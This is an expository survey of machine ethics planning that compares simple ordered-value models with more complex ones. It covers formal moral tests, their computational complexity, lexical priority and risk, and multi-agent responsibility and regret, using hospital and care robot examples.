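# Simplicity, explainability and performance in machine ethics planning

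## Ethical planning and the choice between models

Machine ethics builds systems that take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. It draws on moral philosophy for its standards and computer science for its methods. Speith (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, describes its task as a search for constraints on behaviour that are formal, unambiguous and implementable. For example, hospital staff can act on a request to be considerate to patients, but a robot on the same ward needs the request restated purely in terms of things it can detect and compare.

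*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) borrows the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit agent, such as a cash machine, is designed to have a neutral or good effect, but its software does not represent right or wrong. An explicit agent uses these concepts to make decisions. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveys early examples of explicit agents. One system follows conversations between carers and people with Parkinson's disease, who often lose control of their facial muscles, and steps in when signs such as raised voices suggest that the two are misreading each other. Another, called ETHAN, ranks emergency plans for unmanned aircraft by the ethical principles that each plan would violate.

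ETHAN is an example of ethical planning, in which a formal procedure, called an ethical planning model, ranks whole courses of action by moral standards and selects one. Dennis and Fisher argue that it is more important for such systems to explain their choices than it is for other software. Drivers put up with a satnav that picks an odd route without giving a reason, but they are less likely to accept a system that violates their privacy without giving one. Some ethical planning models can give a reason in one sentence. Others handle a wider range of situations, but their choices take longer to explain.

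### Actions, plans and policies

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) uses a hospital care robot as its example. The robot looks after up to three patients in separate rooms and uses one unit of battery per unit of distance. Once it starts charging at its station, it has to continue until the battery is full. Patients can call it at any time, for anything from a glass of water to resuscitation. The call does not indicate what they need, because patients who could state a priority might always claim the highest one.

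A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means the robot's position, its battery level, the calls waiting and the task behind each call. An *action* moves the world from one state to another, and the robot can either answer a call or charge. A *plan* is a fixed sequence of actions, such as "charge, then go to room 2, then go to room 1". A plan is enough when every action has one known result, but the care robot has only probabilities for what each patient wants. It therefore needs a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state it might be in. For example, a policy could have the robot charge when its battery is low and no call is likely to be urgent, and answer a call otherwise.

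The usual way to choose under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. The designer gives each outcome a number for how good it is, the program multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and it adds up the results for each action:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

Here $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $U(s)$ is the value of that state. Baum and colleagues describe a case where many people would say that maximizing expected value goes wrong. A robot is beside a patient who needs resuscitation now. It has enough power to resuscitate the patient, but not to get back to the charger afterwards. If, for illustration, each rescue counts 100 and there is an 80% chance that two more patients will need resuscitation later, staying yields 100 and leaving to recharge yields 0.8 × 200 = 160, so the robot leaves. Baum and colleagues argue that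 at least some ethicists would condemn this, and that even an ethicist who accepted the arithmetic should hesitate to build such a robot, because nobody who saw it leave would trust it again. They conclude that designers need explicit constraints as well as well-tuned numbers.

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel point out in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* that checking each action as it comes up, instead of judging the whole plan, would rule out any action that makes things worse for a while, even if it is necessary for a much better result later. An everyday example is a robot that goes to charge while a patient waits for water.

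Checking only the end result can miss avoidable harm. Suppose a robot dries a wet ward floor, then spills water on it an hour later. The floor is wet at both the start and the end, so comparing the two shows no harm. Lindner and colleagues instead ask what would have happened if the robot had skipped part of the plan. Without the spill, the floor would be dry, so the harm was avoidable and the plan fails their do-no-harm test.

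### Moral theories and moral uncertainty

Most of the standards come from two families of moral theory. One is utilitarianism, which holds that the right choice is the one whose consequences contain the most good overall. Lindner and colleagues apply this to plans by adding up the values of all the facts that hold in the final state. A plan is permissible if no state the agent could have reached has a higher total. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) observes that designers who train a system with rewards tend towards this family by default, since the rewards attach to outcomes.

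Deontology holds that some actions are wrong in themselves, even if they lead to good outcomes. In the version that Lindner and colleagues use, each action has its own moral value, and a plan is permissible if none of its actions has a negative value.

The utilitarian and deontological tests disagree on one version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the classic version, a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Lindner and colleagues count +5 if the five live and −5 if they die, and +1 or −1 for the one. In both versions, acting scores 5 − 1 = 4 and standing by scores 1 − 5 = −4, so the utilitarian test requires pulling the lever and pushing the man. The deontological test permits pulling the lever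 but forbids the push, because Lindner and colleagues classify pushing a man off a bridge as bad in itself.

A designer may know every fact about the trolley and still not know which of these tests to trust. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* introduces it with the example of Alice, who has £20 and can either eat out or buy four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do in each case but not how much she owes to distant strangers, so she does not know whether the meal is permissible.

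The care robot faces a different problem because the outcomes of its actions are uncertain. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, call this outcome uncertainty and treat it separately from moral uncertainty. Classic dilemmas give little guidance on it because they stipulate exactly what each choice will bring about, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes. A real system can face both kinds of uncertainty at once. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of moral theories to the owners, regulators and affected people who must approve the system before anyone uses it. They expect those people to disagree, so they want a planner that still works when its theories conflict.

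### What "simple" can mean

A model can be simple because it uses few moral concepts, because its decision rule is short, because applying it takes little computation, or because its verdicts come with short explanations. These kinds of simplicity don't always occur together, as the footbridge case shows when we add a third principle from Lindner and colleagues to the other two.

The principle of double effect is an old attempt to define when causing harm is acceptable. It has five conditions: no action in the plan is bad in itself, the agent aims at something good, the agent aims at nothing bad, no harm is a means to the goal, and the good in the final state outweighs the bad.

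| Principle | What the designer must supply | Cost of checking one plan | Verdict on pushing, with the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | A moral value for each action | Linear in the length of the plan | Forbidden: pushing is bad in itself |
| Utilitarian | A value for each fact | PSPACE-complete | Permitted: no reachable state scores higher |
| Double effect | Values for actions and facts, the agent's goals, a test for "means" | co-NP-complete | Forbidden: pushing is bad in itself, and the man's death is a means to the rescue |

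The utilitarian rule fits on one line, but applying it takes the most computation of the three. The problem is PSPACE-complete, and every known method for solving such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The difficulty comes from the phrase "no reachable state", which requires the program to rule out every alternative, including those that only a long and unlikely-looking sequence of actions would reach.

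This also makes it easier to explain why a plan is impermissible than why it is permissible. The program can show that a plan is impermissible by producing one better plan, which anyone can compare with the original. If the plan is permissible, the program can only report that its search found nothing better, and the listener has to take that on trust.

Double effect, by contrast, needs more concepts than the other two and has the longest rule. But just two reasons can explain its verdict on the footbridge case, as Lindner and colleagues note, and both are reasons a person might give.

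Double effect's fourth condition, "Do not use harm as a means", is also a short rule that relies on a demanding concept. To define "means", Lindner and colleagues ask whether the agent would still have reached the goal if the effect had not occurred. Suppose that a robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. The object stays visible if either light is removed, and the goal fails only if both are. A program therefore has to test combinations of actions, and thirty actions that share an effect give more than a billion combinations. This is why checking double effect is co-NP-complete. One well-chosen combination can prove that a plan violates the principle, but no known method avoids a very long search in the worst case.

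Calling one model "simpler" therefore means little without saying in which respect. If a model should be simple so that people can understand its choices, its explanations need to be short. Having few concepts and a short rule matters to the extent that they help shorten the explanations, and needing little computation may not help at all.

Models also differ in whether people can follow them directly or need an added explanation. A nurse with a list of forbidden actions can apply the deontological test herself and will usually foresee the result. She cannot do the same with a policy that a program has computed from probabilities over thousands of states. A person or another program has to explain that policy to her, and the explanation can be incomplete or wrong even when the policy is sound.

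*Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* treats this as a problem for the planner. The robot has one model of its task and the people around it have another, so its best plan may make no sense to them. It can choose a plan closer to what they expect, or keep its own plan and explain it. The care robot could stay with the patient, as any onlooker would expect, or it could leave and tell the onlooker about the two probable emergencies. Staying requires no explanation, but by the robot's estimates it saves fewer lives. Grote and Buchholz discuss a well-known related problem in machine learning, where choosing a model requires balancing predictive accuracy against interpretability.

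### What counts as handling a scenario well

People usually argue for a more complex model by saying that it handles some scenarios better. In this field, a scenario describes a situation with possible actions and outcomes, and a verdict is the model's conclusion about it. Models can be judged by several standards, and one that does well by one standard may do badly by another.

The most natural standard is agreement with considered moral judgment, the view people hold after reflection. This works well when almost everyone shares a view, such as that a robot should not injure a patient to save a minute. But the standard requires some agreement on the right verdict, and Dennis and Fisher list the lack of consensus on morality among the field's basic obstacles. For example, the footbridge case can show that double effect is better than utilitarianism only to people who already believe that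 pushing is wrong.

The choice of scenarios also matters. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes two experiments that Kilov and colleagues published in 2025. On standard vignettes, GPT-4o beat non-expert humans on four of five measures of moral competence. On new scenarios, which mixed the morally relevant details with irrelevant ones, several language models did significantly worse than humans. Those models are old now, and a language model is not a formal planner, but the choice of scenarios is an even greater concern for planners, because in the trolley encodings above, the designers had picked out every relevant fact and assigned it a value before the program started.

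A second standard avoids disputes over verdicts by setting formal requirements that any sensible method should meet. *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection* (Parker, 2023) takes strong dominance as a minimum requirement, meaning that a method must prefer plan A to plan B if A turns out better whatever the other agents do. Parker finds that one plausible rule fails even this requirement. The rule tells an agent to minimize the set of violations for which it might turn out to be responsible.

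Suppose the values in Parker's abstract example are safety, privacy and punctuality, ranked in that order. Plan A will violate exactly one of them, depending on what another agent does. Plan B will always violate both safety and privacy, so it is worse in every case. But the rule picks plan B, because plan A's possible violations include all three values and plan B's include only two. The rule goes wrong by pooling violations that could never happen together. The agent's own ranking of values is enough to show the error, without any moral theory.

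Formal requirements rule out bad methods, but many different methods can meet them. Designers can also compare results over many cases. The benchmark *MoralityGym* (2026) does this for agents that make sequences of decisions, and Parker does it with a small simulation. In the simulation, two agents each choose one of four actions, and a random draw determines which of four values each pair of actions satisfies. The program repeats this 100,000 times for every pairing of decision methods.

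When the agents shared the same values, two optimists, which each chose the plan with the best possible outcome, averaged 33.2 points. An optimist paired with a partner that acted at random averaged only 9. The best method with a random partner averaged 13.7. It minimised a form of regret, defined as the gap between what happened and what the agent could have achieved given the other agent's choice. The ranking of methods therefore depends on which cases the designer expects. It also depends on the points someone chose to assign to each value, such as 40 for one and 10 for another.

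Parker shows that the regret-minimising method can also violate strong dominance when the ranking of two values depends on whether a third holds. This is a defect by the formal standard, but the method gave the best average results of the available options when the partner was unpredictable. How much the defect matters depends on how often such cases occur, which the simulation was not designed to measure.

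Two existing planners illustrate the choice between models. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) uses an ordered-values model, which compares plans by the most important values first and uses lesser values only to break ties. Each preference between plans is decided by a single value or set of values, so it can be explained briefly. The 2025 planner from Kolker and colleagues uses hypothetical retrospection, which judges a choice by whether one could defend it afterwards from each of its possible outcomes. Unlike the ordered-values model, it accounts for probabilities and conflicting moral theories, but its explanations involve a network of arguments and counter-arguments. A designer may therefore have to choose between a model that is easier to explain and one that gives better verdicts in some scenarios.

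## A simple model: values in order of importance

Grandi and colleagues designed their ordered-values model for robots whose values sometimes conflict. In the model, the robot works alone, knows its surroundings and can predict the exact effect of everything it does. Each plan therefore leads to a single course of events, and the program only has to compare how well these courses of events meet the robot's values.

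Their example is a hospital robot that carries blood between storage areas and sometimes to an operation. Someone is standing in its way. The robot can ask the person to move and then wait, or sound a loud air horn. Once the path is clear, it can drive to its destination.

### From a plan to the values it satisfies

For the blood robot, a state records six facts: whether someone is blocking it, whether it is near the operating theatre, whether it has reached its destination, and whether it has caused a delay, annoyed anyone or done something dangerous. Six yes-or-no facts give 2⁶ = 64 possible states.

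An *action theory*, $\gamma$, sets out how actions change these facts. For each action $a$ and fact $p$, $\gamma^+(a,p)$ is the condition under which the action makes the fact true, and $\gamma^-(a,p)$ is the condition under which it makes the fact false. Three of the robot's entries are:

$$\gamma^+(\text{move}, \text{destination}) = \neg\text{blocked}$$
$$\gamma^-(\text{horn}, \text{blocked}) = \text{blocked}$$
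$$\gamma^+(\text{horn}, \text{dangerous}) = \text{theatre}$$

The symbol $\neg$ means "not", so moving gets the robot to its destination if nobody is blocking it. The horn clears a blockage, but it creates a danger if the robot is near the theatre. Under other entries, the horn always annoys people, and asking clears the blockage but always causes a delay. Facts that an action does not affect stay the same. Given a starting state $s_0$ and a plan $\pi$, the program can therefore work out every later state, one action at a time. The resulting sequence of states and actions is the plan's *history*, $H$.

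Values are statements about the whole history. Grandi and colleagues write them in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. If $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are any two statements, the language has four main ways to place them in time:

- $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ ("next"): $\varphi$ holds in the next state.
- $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ ("until"): $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds in every state before that.
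- $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ ("eventually"): $\varphi$ holds now or in at least one later state.
- $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ ("henceforth"): $\varphi$ holds now and in every later state.

"Never harm a human" becomes $\mathsf{G}\neg\text{harmed}$, and "deliver the blood" becomes $\mathsf{F}\,\text{destination}$. The language can also express rules that connect one moment to the next. Grandi and colleagues give the example of closing external doors immediately after opening them in cold weather, which we could write as $\mathsf{G}((\text{cold} \wedge \text{opened}) \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\text{closed})$. Here $\wedge$ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then".

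Designers have to choose the operators carefully. If a robot dries a wet ward floor and later spills water on it, its plan still satisfies $\mathsf{F}\,\text{dry}$, because the floor was dry at some point. A designer who wants the floor to be dry when the plan ends needs $\mathsf{FG}\,\text{dry}$, which means that eventually the floor is dry and stays dry.

The program then checks each value against the history. For a set of values $\Omega$, the values that plan $\pi$ satisfies are

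$$Sat(\Omega,\pi,s_0,\gamma) = \{\varphi \in \Omega : H,0 \models \varphi\}$$

where $H,0 \models \varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true of the history, counting from its first state.

### Ranking the values

If a plan satisfies every value, the robot can follow it. If no plan does, the robot faces what Grandi and colleagues call a *moral conflict*, even when some of the values are only matters of good practice. The blood robot has a conflict only because someone is in its way. Other conflicts arise from every starting state because the robot's actions are too limited. Some are purely logical, such as values that require a door to be always shut and eventually open.

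Suppose a robot must either kill a human or leave a door open, and each option violates one value. A rule of giving up as few values as possible would treat the two options as equally good. Grandi and colleagues therefore follow the philosopher Isaac Levi in using some values only as tiebreakers. They arrange the values in a *value base*, $\overline{\Omega} = (\Omega_1, \ldots, \Omega_m)$, where $\Omega_1$ is the set of most important values and $\Omega_m$ the set of least important ones. A level can hold several values.

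There are two ways to compare plans level by level. The *qualitative ordering* uses set inclusion. Writing $Sat_k(\pi)$ for the values at level $k$ that plan $\pi$ satisfies, plan $\pi_2$ is better than plan $\pi_1$ if there is a level $k$ such that

$$Sat_k(\pi_1) \subset Sat_k(\pi_2) \quad\text{and}\quad Sat_j(\pi_1) = Sat_j(\pi_2) \text{ for every } j < k$$

The symbol $\subset$ means that $\pi_2$ satisfies every value at that level that $\pi_1$ satisfies, and at least one more. The second condition means that the plans satisfy the same values at every more important level. If they satisfy the same values at all levels, they are equally good.

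The *quantitative ordering* compares the number of values that each plan satisfies at each level. The preferred plan is the one that satisfies more values at the first level where the numbers differ. If one plan satisfies privacy and quiet while another satisfies only punctuality, and all three values are on the same level, the first plan is preferred because it satisfies two values rather than one. Set inclusion can't compare these plans, because neither set of values contains the other.

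With either ordering, a best plan never gives up a value needlessly, because a plan that satisfied all the same values and one more would rank higher. The ranking therefore matters only when satisfying one value means giving up another.

### The degree of morality

A robot also has goals, or "desires", which Grandi and colleagues treat as a further set of formulas, $\Omega_D$. The *degree of morality*, $\mu$, is the position of this set in the ranking. If there are $m$ levels of values, $\mu$ is a whole number from 1 to $m+1$. Values at level $\mu$ and below each move down one place to make room for the goals, which come before all values at $\mu = 1$ and after all of them at $\mu = m+1$.

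The blood robot has two levels of values and two goals:

$$\Omega_1 = \{\mathsf{G}\neg\text{dangerous}\} \qquad \Omega_2 = \{\mathsf{G}\neg\text{annoyed}\}$$
$$\Omega_D = \{\mathsf{F}\,\text{destination},\ \mathsf{F}(\text{destination} \wedge \neg\text{delayed})\}$$

Suppose the robot starts blocked and far from the theatre. One plan is to ask and then move. The robot arrives late without annoying or endangering anyone, so this plan satisfies both values and the goal of arriving, but not the goal of arriving without delay. The other plan is to sound the horn and then move. It satisfies the safety value and both goals, but it annoys someone.

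For a routine delivery, $\mu$ is 3 and the goals come last. The plans are equal on safety, so the program moves to the second level, where only asking avoids annoyance. The robot asks. For an urgent delivery to an operation in progress, the hospital could set $\mu$ to 2, which puts the goals ahead of courtesy. Now only the horn satisfies everything at the second level, so the robot uses it. The reason for the choice in each case is the first level at which the plans differ:

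| Situation | Order of levels | First difference | Choice | Reason in one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, far from theatre ($\mu = 3$) | Safety, courtesy, goals | Courtesy | Ask | Both plans are safe, but the horn would annoy someone. |
| Urgent, far from theatre ($\mu = 2$) | Safety, goals, courtesy | Goals | Horn | Both plans are safe, but asking would delay the blood. |
| Urgent, near theatre ($\mu = 2$) | Safety, goals, courtesy | Safety | Ask | The horn would be dangerous here. |
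| Near theatre, goals first ($\mu = 1$) | Goals, safety, courtesy | Goals | Horn | Asking would delay the blood. |

The last row shows why Grandi and colleagues would allow this robot only settings 2 and 3. At $\mu = 1$, it would sound an air horn beside an operating theatre to save time. The explanation for that choice would be as short and clear as the others, so a clear explanation doesn't show that a choice is good.

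These explanations also leave the ranking unjustified. A visitor startled by the horn may accept that asking would have delayed the blood and still want to know why speed came before courtesy. The only reason the model contains is that someone set $\mu$ to 2. To justify that setting, the hospital would have to explain that the delivery was urgent, but the program represents urgency only as that number.

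### Comparing two plans and finding the best one

Comparing two plans takes polynomial time, so doubling the length of the plans multiplies the work by at most a roughly fixed factor. The program works out both histories, checks each value against them, and goes down the levels until it finds a difference. For the blood robot, it checks four formulas against two short histories.

Testing whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, like the utilitarian test from Lindner and colleagues, and the program again has to rule out every alternative. A robot with five actions has about 95 trillion plans of twenty steps, and each extra step multiplies that number by five. Even checking whether the robot faces a moral conflict is PSPACE-complete.

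Grandi and colleagues concede that it is hard to explain briefly why the robot chose a particular plan, and they focus on the narrower question of why that plan was better than another one that somebody proposes. The answer is called a contrastive explanation, and it comes directly from comparing the two plans. The program reports the value, or set of values, at the level where the plans first differ.

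This explanation can be true even when the robot's plan is not the best available. Grandi and colleagues accept that in practice a planner may often be unable to guarantee the best plan. The robot might correctly explain that asking was better than using the horn, even though its search had missed an empty back corridor. If a nurse suggests the corridor, the program can quickly compare the two plans and find that hers is better. Contrastive questions therefore also help people find mistakes, but only if someone thinks of the right alternative.

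The quick comparison depends on the robot acting alone. In 2023, Grandi, Lorini and Parker extended the model to several agents in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*. They proved that when an agent does not know what the others will do, comparing two of its plans by their best or worst possible outcomes is PSPACE-complete.

### The claim about public acceptance

In a short workshop version of the 2022 paper, Grandi and colleagues write that they "feel" one of the model's strengths is its "relative simplicity and ease of understanding". They add that this could be an important factor in whether the public accepts ethical robots.

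They did not test this. Neither version of the paper reports a user study or an implementation, and both leave trials on simple robots to future work. The full version also calls the contrastive explanations "intuitively understandable to humans", but its only support for this is that a single value or set of values decides between two plans.

That argument is plausible for the blood robot, because a porter might give the same reasons. It is weaker for a robot with fifteen values on one level, because the deciding set could be large. People may also find an explanation easy to follow and still reject the robot because they disagree with its ranking. Even if the public did accept the model, that might not be a good reason to prefer it.

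### Ranks or weights

Many planners with several values give each one a numerical weight and add up the weights of those that a plan violates. Grandi and colleagues discuss a 2012 planner of this type by Juma, Hsu and McIlraith, which combines hard constraints with weighted penalties. Grandi and colleagues rejected weights because they wanted a guarantee that many lesser values, such as politeness, could never combine to override an important one, such as safety.

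Weights can provide the same guarantee if the designer chooses them carefully. With ten politeness values worth 1 each, a safety value worth 11 outweighs all of them combined. But if someone adds two more politeness values, the politeness total rises to 12 and the guarantee fails until they also raise the weight for safety. With ranks, the designer can add any number of lesser values without adjusting anything else.

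Philosophers call this kind of ranking *lexical priority*. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith says that one moral requirement has lexical priority over another when a single violation of the first is worse than any number of violations of the second. The standard example is that no number of mild headaches could outweigh an innocent person's life. Judith Jarvis Thomson called this obviously true, but Alastair Norcross has argued against it.

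The guarantee is less attractive when the values are closer in importance. Suppose a hospital ranks privacy above punctual meals. A robot carrying sixty lunches can take a corridor where its camera will record one patient's name on a door, or a detour that makes every lunch late. The ranking requires the detour, no matter how many lunches it delays.

The designer can handle this by adding a value above privacy, such as "never make more than twenty meals late". The robot then takes the corridor, and it can still explain in one sentence that the detour would have made more than twenty meals late. However, each exception makes the value base longer and harder to check, and the designer has to think of it in advance.

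### Values that come in degrees

Each formula is either true or false of a history, and Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that this suits some values badly. One of their examples is the value that greenhouse gas emissions are reduced. A plan that cuts emissions by 1% satisfies this value as fully as one that cuts them by 40%, so the model prefers the first plan if it is also slightly more polite.

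A designer can replace a value of this kind with a series of thresholds. The blood robot's goals already work this way, since arriving is one goal and arriving without delay is another. A hospital could also use "never more than five minutes late" and "never more than thirty minutes late" as separate values, with the second ranked higher. The drawback is that small differences matter a great deal near a threshold and not at all elsewhere. Arriving 31 minutes late would be much worse than 29 minutes late, while 6 and 29 minutes would count as the same.

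Repeated violations raise a similar problem. Once the blood robot has sounded its horn, it has violated $\mathsf{G}\neg\text{annoyed}$, and that value does not discourage it from sounding the horn ten more times. Grandi and colleagues note that a 2016 model by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues can track repeated violations. That model also ranks values in a way that matches the quantitative ordering, but it can only handle violations that a rule attributes to a single action. It could penalise each use of the horn, but it could not express a value such as $\mathsf{FG}\,\text{dry}$, which concerns the outcome of a whole sequence of actions.

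### Small risks of serious harm

In this model, a plan either harms someone or does not. In a real corridor, every trip has some small chance of a collision, so a designer has to decide how "never harm" applies to a risk. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that every available answer creates problems for a strict ranking.

If the value forbids any risk at all, the robot cannot move, but it cannot stand still either, because a patient may be waiting for the blood. Every plan then violates the top value, so that value cannot help the robot choose between them. If the value forbids only harm that is certain, it almost never applies, and the robot could drive through a crowd with a 90% chance of hitting someone.

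The natural compromise is a threshold, such as forbidding any plan with more than a 1% chance of harm. Suppose two deliveries each have an independent 0.6% chance of causing harm. Each is acceptable alone, but the chance of harm from doing both is 1 − 0.994², or about 1.2%, so a plan that includes both is forbidden. The robot could get around the limit by treating the same work as two plans. Huemer considers it a serious defect for a theory to permit each of two acts, whether or not the agent does the other, but forbid doing both. He raises the same problem for criminal trials. Under any standard of proof short of certainty, a court system will almost surely punish some innocent people eventually, even if each conviction meets the standard.

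Smith shows that we can't avoid these problems by giving the worst outcome an infinitely negative value, a common way to represent lexical priority in decision theory. Suppose a doctor must choose between three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but have a 0.2, 0.01 or 0.00000001 chance of killing the patient. The doctor should clearly choose the last. But negative infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still negative infinity, so all three drugs count as equally bad.

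Smith's approach builds on work by Chad Lee-Stronach. It keeps separate scores for different kinds of value and allows the agent to ignore sufficiently small risks, called *de minimis* risks. If probability determines which risks are small enough, Huemer's problem returns, because many ignorable risks can add up to one that matters. Smith therefore proposes to define ignorable risks by how abnormal the bad outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. This would avoid the problem if degrees of abnormality do not add up as probabilities do. But a hospital would then need to rank abnormal events as well as values, and over thousands of deliveries the risks that its robots ignored could still injure someone.

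Another option is to define the most important values in terms of actions instead of outcomes. The 2023 version of the model allows this, because its formulas can refer to what an agent does. A robot can be sure that it will never sound its horn, even though it can't be sure that it will never harm anyone. This works less well when the rule depends on circumstances. A robot with a faulty map may be unsure whether it is near the theatre, which again raises the question of how much risk to accept.

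### Plans that set inclusion cannot compare

Grandi and colleagues also describe a childcare robot that shares out toys between two children, Adam and Beth. Its most important values, both on the same level, are that Adam gets at least one toy and that Beth does. If the robot has only one toy, it can satisfy either value but not both. Neither set of satisfied values contains the other, so the qualitative ordering cannot compare giving the toy to Adam with giving it to Beth.

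Less important values cannot decide between the two plans, because the qualitative ordering moves down a level only if the plans satisfy exactly the same values above it, and these plans do not. Suppose the robot's least important value is to keep off wet floors, and it would have to cross a freshly mopped floor to reach Beth. That seems a good enough reason to give the toy to Adam, but it has no effect on the ordering. Pairs of plans like this have no deciding value to report, so the 2022 paper's claim that one always exists is too strong.

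Counting solves this case. Each plan satisfies one of the two top values, so the program moves to the lower levels and eventually finds the wet floor. The quantitative ordering can always compare two plans, but its results depend on how the designer divides up the values. Suppose one plan breaches a patient's privacy, another annoys both visitors and staff, and all these values are on the same level. If "do not annoy visitors" and "do not annoy staff" are separate values, the second plan loses because it has two violations. If the designer merges them into "do not annoy anyone", the plans tie.

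Grandi and colleagues suggest that leaving some plans incomparable can be useful in ethical dilemmas. It lets a robot distinguish a real dilemma from a case where two plans satisfy exactly the same values. The childcare robot could report that it has one toy and that its ranking of values gives no reason to prefer either child, and leave the choice to a carer.

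## What more complex models handle better

The ordered-values model that Grandi and colleagues designed suits a robot that acts alone and can predict every effect of its actions. In a hospital, people and other machines act too, and the same action can turn out well or badly. Some of the more complex models handle other agents but don't use probabilities. Others handle probabilities, and several moral theories at once, but treat the robot as the only decision-maker.

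### When the result depends on other agents

*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) uses the example of an autonomous car approaching a junction. The car's software has no information on whether a second car nearby has already crossed. Each car can move or stay put. A car that moves alone gets across, but if both try to cross at once, they collide.

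Suppose the first car's most important value is to avoid a collision, and its next is to get across. The outcome of moving now depends on the other car:

| First car's plan | Other car stays put or has already crossed | Other car moves |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Gets across safely | Collides |
| Stay put | Safe, but does not get across | Safe, but does not get across |

*Optimistic comparison* ranks plans by their best possible outcomes, so the car moves, while *pessimistic comparison* ranks them by their worst, so the car stays put. If two cars arrive together, they will collide if both use optimistic comparison and wait for each other indefinitely if both use pessimistic comparison.

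These rules sometimes give no way to choose between actions. In an example from Grandi and colleagues, several agents share the goal of emptying a bin. If one of them does nothing, the best possible outcome is still an empty bin, because another agent may empty it. Optimistic comparison therefore rates doing nothing as highly as emptying the bin.

Pessimistic comparison fails in a version of the toy-sharing example. The robot starts with all the toys, and its values are that each child gets at least one, that nobody takes a toy from anyone else, and that the children end up with equal numbers. If two agents try to move the same toy in different ways, it stays where it is. In the worst case, Adam blocks everything the robot tries while Beth moves toys to violate as many values as possible. This worst case is equally bad whatever the robot plans, so a plan to snatch a toy and a plan to share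 rank equally under this rule.

Grandi and colleagues propose that the robot also consider what it could be to blame for. An agent is *passively responsible* for an outcome if it could have prevented the outcome by acting differently while everyone else did the same. It is *actively responsible* if its own plan guaranteed the outcome whatever the others did. An agent risks passive responsibility for a full bin unless it empties the bin. A robot that snatches a toy is actively responsible for breaking the rule against taking toys. If it leaves other people's toys alone, it is not to blame for breaking the rule, even if Beth snatches one.

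Responsibility therefore distinguishes the plans in both examples, but it is hard to compute. Checking whether an agent could be to blame for violating a value is PSPACE-complete, as are optimistic and pessimistic comparison.

### Minimising regret

Parker turns responsibility into a complete method for comparing plans. For each plan, the method finds the response from other agents that would leave the agent with the most regret, then selects the plan with the least regret in that worst case. Parker measures regret in two ways, which can lead to different choices.

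In one of Parker's examples, an agent has four plans and another agent has two possible responses. Three of the values are worth 10 points each and the fourth is worth 6. Adding up the points for the values that each plan satisfies gives:

| Plan | Points if the other agent does X | Points if the other agent does Y | Largest shortfall from the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 6 |
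| 3 | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 20 |

Optimistic comparison chooses plan 1, which could score 36. Pessimistic comparison chooses plan 4, which never scores less than 16.

*Consistent regret* is the shortfall in the last column. If the other agent does Y, the best score is 16, so plan 1 falls short by 6. If the other agent does X, the best score is 36, so plan 4 falls short by 20. Minimising consistent regret therefore rules out plan 4 and leaves the other three tied.

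Parker's simpler measure treats each value separately. If the other agent does Y, plan 1 satisfies only the first value. The agent could have satisfied the second with plan 2, the third with plan 3 or the fourth with plan 4, but no plan would have satisfied all three. The simpler measure still counts all three against plan 1. It gives plan 1 a worst case of 10 − 26 = −16 and plan 4 a worst case of −14, so the agent chooses plan 4. Consistent regret avoids this mistake by comparing each plan only with results that a single other plan could have achieved.

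The three-way tie is also a weakness, because plan 1 is never worse than plan 2 and is sometimes better. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) combines regret minimisation with a further test that would exclude plan 2. It also links the strategies that pass both tests to those that minimise responsibility.

More elaborate rules can lead to worse mistakes. Parker's rule of minimising the set of violations an agent might be responsible for can rank a plan that always violates the two most important values above a plan that only ever violates one value. Both forms of regret minimisation can also select a plan that is worse than an alternative in every case.

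Suppose a care robot has three values: that a patient has visitors, that the robot keeps the patient company, and that the patient has privacy. Company matters more than privacy when the patient is alone, but privacy matters more when visitors are there. If visitors will come whatever the robot does, it should leave the room. However, regret covers only the values that the agent could have affected, so the calculation ignores the visitors and compares only company and privacy. Without the visitors, company ranks higher, so the robot stays, although leaving is better in every possible case.

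This mistake cannot occur if each value has a fixed weight, because the importance of one value then never depends on another.

### Which rule does best

In Parker's simulation, two agents each choose one of four actions, and a random draw decides which of four values the pair satisfies. Each agent's weights for these values are fixed. In the first experiment, both agents weight the values at 40, 10, 0 and −50, so the last "value" is something to avoid and the best possible score is 50. In another experiment, the agents disagree, and the value worth 40 to one is worth 0 to the other.

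| Method | Same values, partner uses same method | Same values, random partner | Different values, partner uses same method | Different values, random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 33.2 | 9.0 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Pessimistic | 14.6 | 12.3 | 15.9 | 12.3 |
| Simple regret | 19.5 | 13.1 | 19.0 | 13.3 |
| Consistent regret | 21.9 | 13.7 | 20.3 | 13.7 |

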